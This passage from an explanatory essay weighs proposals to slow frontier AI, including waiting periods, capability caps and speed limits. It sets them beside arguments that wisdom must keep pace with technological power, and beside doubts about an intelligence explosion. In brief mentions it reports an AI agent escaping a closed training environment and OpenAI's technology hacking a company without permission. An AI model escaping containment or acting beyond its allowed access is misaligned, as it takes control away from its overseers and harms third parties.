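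The same limit applies to a single company. If the leader stops, the most advanced AI stands still only until the next company catches up, so a leader three months ahead can delay progress by at most three months, unless its example persuades others. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that a company should stop anyway, because anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whether or not competitors do the same. He supports a position called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Raising awareness matters because one company stopping alone causes so little delay.

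Companies' actions do not clearly support either side. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and the Center for AI Safety criticised that decision in November when it organised a public statement calling the company unsafe. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic later delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that no incident prompted this delay, and that it helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Companies can evidently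 wait for weeks despite competition, but Benson-Tilsen's plan might need decades.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

The proposals of late 2026 mostly ask for less than a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) supports them by arguing that extra time has become more useful. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people were already calling for one, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. Trying to fix them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now models misbehave in revealing ways, and he believes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Amodei would use the time differently from Benson-Tilsen, because he expects today's researchers, working with today's models, to make enough progress.

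Critics suspect the companies' motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had called for a pause days after filing for a stock market listing, and that sceptics saw the call as a business strategy by a company that was still racing to develop AI. A selfish motive is a good reason to ask who would check that the companies comply, though it would not make a proposal wrong.

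The GovAI paper, by Alan Chan and colleagues, appeared in late September. It recommends measures to governments including a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, ways to shut down high-stakes experiments, and international agreements to slow progress if necessary. Its authors include people at rival companies, among them Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The time gained from a speed limit would depend on where governments set it. If an intelligence explosion would otherwise compress five years of progress into six months, a limit that held AI to its old pace would give people another four and a half years. To enforce it, governments would need a reliable measure of capability and some power over developers abroad.

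Amodei's version of a speed limit is a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. He suggests that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

Häggström calculated how much time the shorter wait might add. If AI is six generations away from escaping human control, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. The same calculation with waits of 60 to 90 days gives roughly 12 to 18 months, about what Amodei says would help. Häggström's figure is a high estimate because it assumes that all other progress stops during each wait. But Anthropic's staff could keep working with older models, and its competitors have not promised to wait.

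The wait also limits the number of AI generations per year, an effect the sum leaves out. In Ray Solomonoff's example of a speed explosion, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so any number of doublings fits into four years. A fixed wait prevents this. If every generation needs the one before it and must wait 14 days for it, there can be at most 26 generations a year, however capable the models become. A 90-day wait allows only four. But the rule does not limit how much better each generation may be, and four very large steps in a year could still be more than people can follow.

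### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as well as on how fast AI advances. According to Constantin's summary, AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

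In principle, this could give people more time than any fixed wait, because a company could not advance until it showed that its safeguards were adequate. But nobody can say how much time it would give. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to one that didn't.

It does suggest a yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict the next word fragment. The logarithm of its perplexity is called its "loss", and a lower loss means better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's unpublished code was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once their loss fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms,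 as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct fragment rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany large changes in ability.

Mowshowitz welcomed the idea in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) and considers perplexity a good candidate for one such metric. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was more doubtful about basing a limit on it. On 4 December he published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw several problems with using it as a limit. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so their scores are not comparable. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o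 and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

A cap on loss alone would therefore have allowed o1 as if it were no more capable than GPT-4o. It would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". A limit would also need other measurements, as Pachocki's version allows, and Kaplan mentions outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

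Perplexity also has no natural human level to compare models against. OpenAI wants to limit how far AI exceeds people, but skill at guessing the next fragment of a file is a poor measure of programming ability. The company therefore proposes that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is closer to what matters for human control, but it turns a limit on intelligence into a judgement about oversight, and the companies would have an interest in judging leniently.

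No agreement among companies would bind a government that wanted to go faster. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, addressed governments on the same day as Altman and Brockman. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, reports his call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham hopes to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to win support for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. The plan includes no waiting period, so it would give people more time only if countries took the principle of human control to mean that some systems must wait.

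Altman repeated his call for limits in a podcast released on 6 December. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called it a regretful conclusion for a natural accelerationist. He also said the world was "on the eve of the singularity", although in July he had said it was already here. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he did not think the cap had to be permanent, because "people will get smarter".

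Altman's remark brings his proposal close to Yudkowsky and Soares's, in which AI waits while people improve. But his limit could also rise when safety methods get better, perhaps within a few years. If it could rise only when people got smarter, it might not do so for decades, since even the first of the children Benson-Tilsen hopes for would still be at school in the 2040s.

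## The view that wisdom must grow as fast as power

Even if people get smarter, as Altman expects, they may go on using technology badly. According to a tradition older than the electronic computer, people lack wisdom. Wisdom here means good judgement about which goals to pursue and which risks to take, and it includes a group's ability to act on that judgement together. Most writers in this tradition don't oppose technology, but they think people can safely go on gaining power only if their wisdom grows as fast.

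### From Russell to Ord

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) in reply to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had described an attractive future shaped by science. Russell compared people to dogs, which overeat whenever they can because they inherited the fierce appetite that wolves need when food is hard to find. People inherited a taste for power and rivalry, and science had suddenly given them far greater means to indulge it. He called the danger "over-fighting". Science had made nations richer and better organised without giving anyone more self-control or kindliness.

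Russell thought intelligence would be enough if people were rational, since what benefits one person mostly benefits others too in the long run. But passions distort people's view of their own interests. He imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with a substance that makes them benevolent. The physiologists would have to take the drug themselves first, or they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting army recruits with something to make them ferocious. Anyone who hopes to make people more moral with drugs or genes faces the same question of who would choose to use them. Russell's only solid hope was a world government, which he expected one group, perhaps the United States, to impose by force. He wasn't sure that this would be better than the collapse of civilisation.

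In *Can we survive technology?*, John von Neumann (1955) explained why the danger had become acute by the middle of the century. Human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, so faster technology had mainly let people do larger things over a wider area in the same time. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, people coped by expanding into new territory and forming larger political units, but by 1955 they were running out of room. A minor invention in nuclear weaponry might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. Von Neumann knew of no cure and recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He wrote that these would take patience, flexibility and intelligence, but did not list kindliness, which Russell thought essential.

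The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), by Brian Tomasik, opens with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's complaint that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this idea to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that people before an intelligence explosion are "like small children playing with a bomb". Adults who know what a bomb is can behave in much the same way. *Urgent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only afterwards.

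In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2016) described a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. In the past, people could fall behind for a while and still catch up. They invented fire and later fire extinguishers, cars and later seat belts. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI, Tegmark argues, they may have only one chance to get things right.

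In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives his best guess that humanity ran about a one in a hundred risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse in the twentieth century, and that the risk of losing its long-term potential this century is about one in six. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have less than an even chance of getting through the next four centuries. Ord expects the risk to rise if power keeps outgrowing wisdom, though he thinks humanity will probably come through. These figures are his own judgements, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

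### What these writers mean by wisdom

The word "wisdom" covers at least four abilities in these works:

- knowing what to value, which for Russell meant kindliness, and which Ord sees in the growing recognition that women, foreigners and minorities count morally
- foresight, or working out what a technology will do before it does it
- awareness of the limits of one's own knowledge, as in von Neumann's warning that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong
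- collective action, or getting many people to do what each of them would like everyone to do

Tegmark gives most weight to collective action. He blames bad Nash equilibria for the slow response to climate change and for more than a dozen occasions when nuclear war nearly started by accident. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and in a bad one, everybody would do better if they all changed together. Two AI companies are in a bad equilibrium if they race because neither trusts the other to hold back.

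A society can have one of these abilities and lack another. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, neither the American president John F. Kennedy nor the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted a nuclear war, and by Ord's account both went to great lengths to resist their own hawks. They knew what to value, but the Americans did not realise how little they knew about Cuba. They had found 48 missiles there and assumed that the Soviets would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. But the Soviets had brought 158 nuclear warheads, more than 90 of them for tactical weapons that could destroy an invasion fleet.

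Khrushchev could not rely on his own forces either. On 27 October a Soviet general shot down an American spy plane against his orders. Kennedy had agreed beforehand to attack Cuba if this happened, but changed his mind. The same day an American warship dropped warning charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which was out of radio contact. Its captain thought war might have begun and told his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. On any of the other three submarines, the agreement of these two officers would have been enough to launch it. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board B-59, and he refused. Ord estimates that the crisis had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war.

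Foresight came even later, as researchers did not begin to study nuclear winter until the 1980s. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would darken the sky for years and could starve billions of people, many of them in countries that had taken no part in the war. The leaders of 1962 had been running that risk without knowing it. Even after governments knew, they found it hard to act together. When Ord's book came out in 2020, the United States and Russia still kept many missiles ready to launch within ten minutes, because each could destroy most of the other's missiles with half an hour's warning. Keeping missiles on such high alert makes an accidental war more likely, but a country that took only its own missiles off alert would be more exposed to attack.

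### The argument and its weak points

Put together, these writers' claims make an argument:

1. Technology increases people's power to do harm that nobody can undo.
2. To avoid that harm, people need judgement and coordination.
3. Judgement and coordination grow more slowly than power.
4. People cannot learn from a mistake that is final.
5. So they must speed up the growth of wisdom or slow down the growth of power.

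One objection to the first premise is that technology also protects people. Ord agrees that without it, a natural disaster would eventually cause human extinction, but he replies that the dangers people create are now greater than all the natural ones combined. The age of *Homo sapiens*, about 2,000 centuries, supports him by suggesting that natural risks are low. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of causing extinction each century, the odds against surviving this long would have been about 500 million to one.

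It is hard to know how much harm future technology will make possible. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years without endangering themselves. But this generalises from one case, since we know of only one species that has built a technological civilisation. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", which are simple instructions, cheap to carry out, that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of any such recipe, but Nielsen thinks people will probably discover some if research continues under today's institutions. He admits that this is largely an intuition, and that people with different training often have the opposite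 one.

The second premise may overstate how much wisdom people need, because self-interest often keeps them out of trouble. For example, leaders have reason to avoid nuclear war because nobody gains from it. Engineers can also remove a danger without changing anyone's character, for example by making clean energy cheaper than coal. But self-interest nearly failed in the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the American and Soviet leaders almost started a war that neither wanted. And clean energy took decades of public support before it could compete on price, so some governments needed foresight.

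Ord supplies the best evidence against the third premise. Before the Industrial Revolution about one person in ten could read and write, and now more than eight in ten can. Over the same period reformers won rights for women and minorities, and people became less willing to accept violence. There is also no common unit for comparing the growth of wisdom with the growth of power. The premise is easier to defend if it is about sudden jumps in power. A single bomb did the damage of thousands of conventional bombs at Hiroshima, and within a decade one thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War. Laws and habits rarely change that abruptly. For AI, the useful comparison is between safety research and capabilities research. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), many commentators think safety research is advancing substantially more slowly, though this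 is a report of opinion rather than a measurement.

People can often learn from near misses, even when the full disaster would be final. Within a year of the Cuban crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. But people learn only from the near misses they hear about. The public did not learn what had happened on B-59 until decades later, and the American officials who drew lessons from the crisis in 1962 did not know about the tactical warheads.

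*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people learn how dangerous a technology is partly by developing it and partly by waiting. Developing it is risky because it can't be undone, but waiting delays benefits that people want soon. Restraint has option value because people can still stop if bad news arrives while they wait, though this value is small if they learn nothing in that time.

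The conclusion offers two remedies, and each has its critics. One criticism of speeding up wisdom is that hardly anyone says how much wisdom people would need. For an even chance of lasting another 100,000 years, the risk that Ord puts at one in six per century would have to fall to about one in 1,400, a roughly 240-fold reduction. Better forecasting and more patient parliaments would help, but nobody has shown that they would help that much. A defender can answer that wisdom sometimes removes a danger altogether. *Differential Technology Development* describes how governments agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before anyone had used them on a battlefield. Governments did act in advance in that case, although interest in such weapons appears to have been low.

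Slowing the growth of power would mean giving up some of the benefits of science. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the benefits of a year of scientific research with the danger it may bring on. The two balance if dangerous new technology adds about 0.132 per cent to the yearly risk of death. Specialists in the relevant fields put the added risk at 0.0385 per cent, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.0021 per cent. On either estimate, a year without science would do more harm than good. A pause would help even less if the dangerous knowledge were already available. But Ord's estimate of one in six per century, spread evenly, comes to about 0.18 per cent a year, which is above the break-even point. His figure includes risks that a pause in science would not remove, so the comparison is rough, but it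 shows that the answer depends heavily on whose estimate of the danger one accepts.

Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. Stephen McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligence could reduce most other risks, such as those from engineered diseases. Postponing it would give researchers more time to make it safe, but would also postpone this protection. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to increase it if the risk from AI is low.

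### Differential progress

These objections count most against slowing everything down. An alternative is differential progress, which means speeding up knowledge that makes the world safer relative to knowledge that makes it more dangerous. Bostrom proposed a version of this idea for technology. Under his technology completion conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give them, unless research effectively stops. If so, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, but people may still be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

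The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to begin long sea voyages before they invented vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. He lists ways for one technology to make another less dangerous. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as when a coal plant captures its carbon. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects, as vaccines do, and substitutes remove the need for it. He prefers developing these technologies faster to relying on bans, which tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand.

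Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, cite low-emission technology as evidence that governments can do this on purpose. To copy the example, policymakers need to anticipate a technology's effects and be able to change the timing of its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable".

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the idea from technology to knowledge in general and called it "differential intellectual progress". For AI, this would mean that work on the scientific and philosophical problems of safety moves faster than work on capabilities. Tomasik would add the social sciences, a broad education and institutions that help countries cooperate. He imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology very quickly, to the verge of general AI. Their ideas and institutions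 would have improved too, but without the centuries of reflection that actually followed. On this view, how much wisdom people have when they reach a given level of technology matters more than how much they gain per year.

It is often hard to tell which kind of knowledge a discovery provides. Nielsen mentions an experiment in which researchers accidentally made the mousepox virus much deadlier. Later work produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice. Vaccine developers could learn from this that somebody might do the same to smallpox, but so could anyone who wanted to try. Whether the work made the world safer depends on which group makes better use of it, and nobody could have known that from the laboratory results.

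Tomasik finds the same difficulty with some proposed sources of wisdom. Better forecasting tools might help governments respond to AI, but they would also speed up technology, and armies might use them to compete harder. Education produces both philosophers and weapons designers. Intelligence augmentation is doubtful too, since it improves safety only if the people it makes cleverer also judge better. Nielsen also warns that brain interfaces could create new risks of misuse. An AI that gave good advice would be a source of wisdom only for people who could tell the advice was good.

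Von Neumann rejected this approach before it had a name. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the ...". Even military secrecy, the most determined attempt to separate them, worked for perhaps half a decade at a time. *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes him to mean that differential technological development is doomed, and disagrees.

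Differential progress requires only a head start. Von Neumann was right that nobody can keep dangerous knowledge separate for good, but he accepted that even a few years could be important in military matters. If researchers design a vaccine five years before anyone can make the disease it prevents, health services have five years to produce it and get it to people. But if an intelligence explosion compressed those five years of research into six months, factories, regulators and clinics would have six months to do the same work.

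## The view that technology will not run away from human decisions

Differential progress is worth pursuing only if technology might otherwise outpace human judgement, and many scientists and philosophers doubt that it will. Some think AI progress will face too many obstacles to become explosive. Others expect AI to become very capable but think organisations will take decades to put it to use. A few object to ranking machines above people at all.

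### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in an essay, which the research group AI Impacts summarizes in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough for human-level AI, because people would also have to produce the software. That would require understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of this by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

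Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". The further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, according to a passage that the economist Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* gives their example of a bird. A complete diagram of its anatomy would not let a programmer simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. Allen and Greaves allowed that a rare insight might speed things up. They also accepted that a singularity "might one day occur", according to the extract in *Existential risk from AI*, but thought it was a very long way off. They therefore reject Kurzweil's date more than Chalmers's first premise, which says only that AI will arrive within centuries.

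Kurzweil complained in a rebuttal, which the blog post *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) reprints, that Allen seemed not to have read his book. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, made the better point that engineers can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He was thinking of brain scans, but companies trained language models on human writing without them. By 2026 some of these models were solving open mathematical problems. Allen and Greaves may have been right about neuroscience, but progress in AI did not depend on it. The complexity brake still slows efforts to learn how such a model reaches its conclusions, so it may now hinder human oversight more than AI development.

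### Intelligence and its surroundings

In a November 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet challenged Good's claim that a cleverer machine could design one cleverer still. He argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence, because a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that human intelligence is mostly stored in civilisation and that "our environment, not our brain" is the bottleneck. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would gain little. Chollet also pointed out that scientific discoveries already give scientists better tools for further research. Yet it takes ever more effort to keep progress steady, and he expected intelligence to grow at a similar, linear pace, as Mind Matters (2018)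 reports.

Yudkowsky replied nine days later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. Chollet had mocked the idea that intelligence gives its owner almost supernatural power over the environment. Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of how a chimpanzee might see a human, and that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic from the standpoint of 1517.

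People in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017, so the difference between them comes from accumulated knowledge and tools, as Chollet would say. But chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn science, so the brain matters too.

Yudkowsky also mentioned how quickly programs had recently improved at the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so it could produce its own environment as fast as its computers allowed. A computer can also check a mathematical proof, but to test a drug, someone has to give it to patients and wait. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

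Chollet's bottleneck therefore remains wherever real-world feedback is slow. His claim that general intelligence does not exist has held up less well, since a single model can now write software, prove theorems and summarise case law. Training data also turned out to provide the culture that he thought a lone machine would lack.

### Can the growth last?

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against runaway AI improvement. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that AI would then keep improving fast enough, for enough generations, to leave people far behind.

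Ordinary growth in intelligence would not make technology run away from human decisions. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a model of Nick Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. This is called hyperbolic growth, and real quantities do not grow this way for long. A 1960 model of world population predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, but with that year almost over, there are a little over eight billion.

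Thorstad expects AI research to slow down because good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the semiconductor industry increased its research effort eighteenfold. That increase undermines Bostrom's model, because he had cited Moore's law as progress from roughly constant effort.

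But the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If each doubling in Solomonoff's speed explosion also took 14 per cent more work than the last, the endless series would still finish in less than five years, instead of four. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided that AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Whether this happens in AI software depends on the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

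If difficulty rises steeply enough, the process levels off. Gwern quotes an example by the writer Ramez Naam, in which a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. Naam calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design only something 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. But by the same calculation, the team could not have built anything more intelligent than itself. If the rule is adjusted so that the team can build the AI, the AI's successor is 1.4 times as intelligent as the AI, later gains shrink, and no successor exceeds four times the team's intelligence. This would not be an explosion in Thorstad's sense, though the people supervising such a machine might not notice the difference.

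Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. As with Licklider's partnership, if engineers cannot speed up a tenth of the work, the whole can become at most ten times as fast, however much they speed up the rest. Solomonoff's programs would need somebody to build each new generation of chips, and the factories take years to build. Software improvements don't require new factories, but researchers still need computers to test them on.

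He also argues that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in Elo rating, the usual measure of a player's strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Whether progress counts as linear depends on the unit of measurement, and there is no natural unit for intelligence.

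Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. Researchers have since proposed the time horizon, which has grown exponentially for years. It is the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Thorstad could reply that the tasks mostly have answers that are easy to check, and that a few years of fast growth don't show that it will last. He makes the same complaint about Chalmers, who supported his proportionality thesis by contrasting Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing important. That is one observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than him but could not have designed a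 computer.

Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the Singularity hypothesis is false. The AI researchers in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) are far less ready to reject a milder claim, that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil gives this about a 20 per cent chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50. Thorstad is arguing against the prediction of a machine hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person, so he could be right and AI could still surpass every expert who tries to keep up with it.

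### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether fast progress in the laboratory means fast change outside it, though they mostly don't challenge the feedback loop itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight Institute, they call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but as a tool that people can and should control.

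Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that forecasts tend to treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns these into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the product's spread through the economy, as organisations rearrange their work around it. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so they expect the largest effects to take decades, which would leave people time to adjust. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years.

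Narayanan and Kapoor also divide intelligence into capability and power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say that by doing so they "rebut the notion that human labor will be superfluous". A system may be able to plan a company's investments brilliantly but have no authority to spend money. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. They oppose drastic measures against superintelligence and prefer to make society more resilient, because they think such measures would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

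Their position has shifted. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they held that their thesis would survive even if AI learned to improve itself. By July 2026 Narayanan was more cautious. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and says self-improving AI could cause one. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, STABL, that will look for early signs of self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but say human and organisational change will hold back its effects. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet carry out open-ended research.

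Those who expect an intelligence explosion reply that diffusion may not be slow. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the long delay and the strict speed limits. Even if hospitals and law firms adopt AI slowly, an explosion would need only AI companies to adopt it, and they have strong reasons to do so quickly. Narayanan himself told an audience of AI researchers that their field was the first to face the question of how to adapt.

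AI can also affect people who never adopted it. The company that OpenAI's technology hacked in July 2026 had not decided to let it in. The system's capability gave it some power without anyone's permission, so the distinction between capability and power is less secure than it was in 2025. Human decisions still limit how fast most beneficial uses spread, since a hospital, for example, has to choose to change how it works.

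Even where people set the pace, they may give up control voluntarily. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI, which makes the word "normal" seem odd. Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some of the bottlenecks, for example by making drug testing faster. This would benefit patients, but each delay removed reduces the time that the argument relies on.

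Each side has also tried to explain why the other is popular. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that *AI as Normal Technology* appeals to people mainly because they would like it to be true, a wish its own author shares. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), call it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate. But Good's argument predates the 1990s, and it would not be wrong just because it came from fiction.

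### What "superhuman" leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the comparison on which the argument rests. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes asking the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She thinks calling machines superhuman leads people to see themselves as slow machines and to value their own agency less. People who believe that a machine surpasses them in everything important have little reason to insist on making decisions themselves.

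Bengio answered that the brain is a machine too, so a silicon machine should be able to perform the same computations. Vallor told Nautilus that brains and machine-learning models resemble each other only superficially. In a 2026 seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, she also challenged the concept of general intelligence itself. By contrast, four academics in San Diego and Virginia argue that today's AI already has general intelligence, in an article described by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, however fast it calculates.

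Part of Vallor's description of AI is now out of date. She wrote in 2024 that AI systems "can answer the questions we choose to ask", but some now pursue goals for hours and do things that nobody asked for. Her main point still holds, because a machine's ability to produce a mathematical proof or hack a system does not show that it feels anything or cares what happens to anyone.

Even if AI systems lack empathy and moral intelligence, as Vallor argues, technology could still run away from human decisions. Good's argument depends only on there being a machine that can design better machines, and a system without those qualities could be excellent at that. People would then have to supply the missing judgement themselves, as fast as the system worked.

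## How fast AI improves and how fast institutions decide

How quickly people would have to make judgements depends on what happens once AI systems do most AI research. Each improvement might make the next one come sooner, or progress might slow as good ideas run out. Economists have models of research that distinguish these two cases, and since 2025 they have had some evidence to use in them.

### When research speeds itself up

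Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*: how many times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research effort so far. The reasoning goes like this:

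1. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of research done each month is therefore proportional to the level of the software, *S*.
2. Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of *S* takes more work than the one before. By the definition of *r*, it takes 2 to the power of 1/*r* times as much.
3. Twice as many researchers do that work. To find how long a doubling takes compared with the one before, divide the increase in work by two.

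At *r* = 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much work as the last and takes 0.79 times as long, so progress accelerates. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much work and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. At *r* = 1, the extra researchers offset the extra work, so each doubling takes as long as the last. Economists write this relationship as a growth rate of *S* proportional to *S* to the power of (1 − 1/*r*).

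Small differences in *r* add up. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. If the first doubling under full automation also took six months, the next nine would go as follows:

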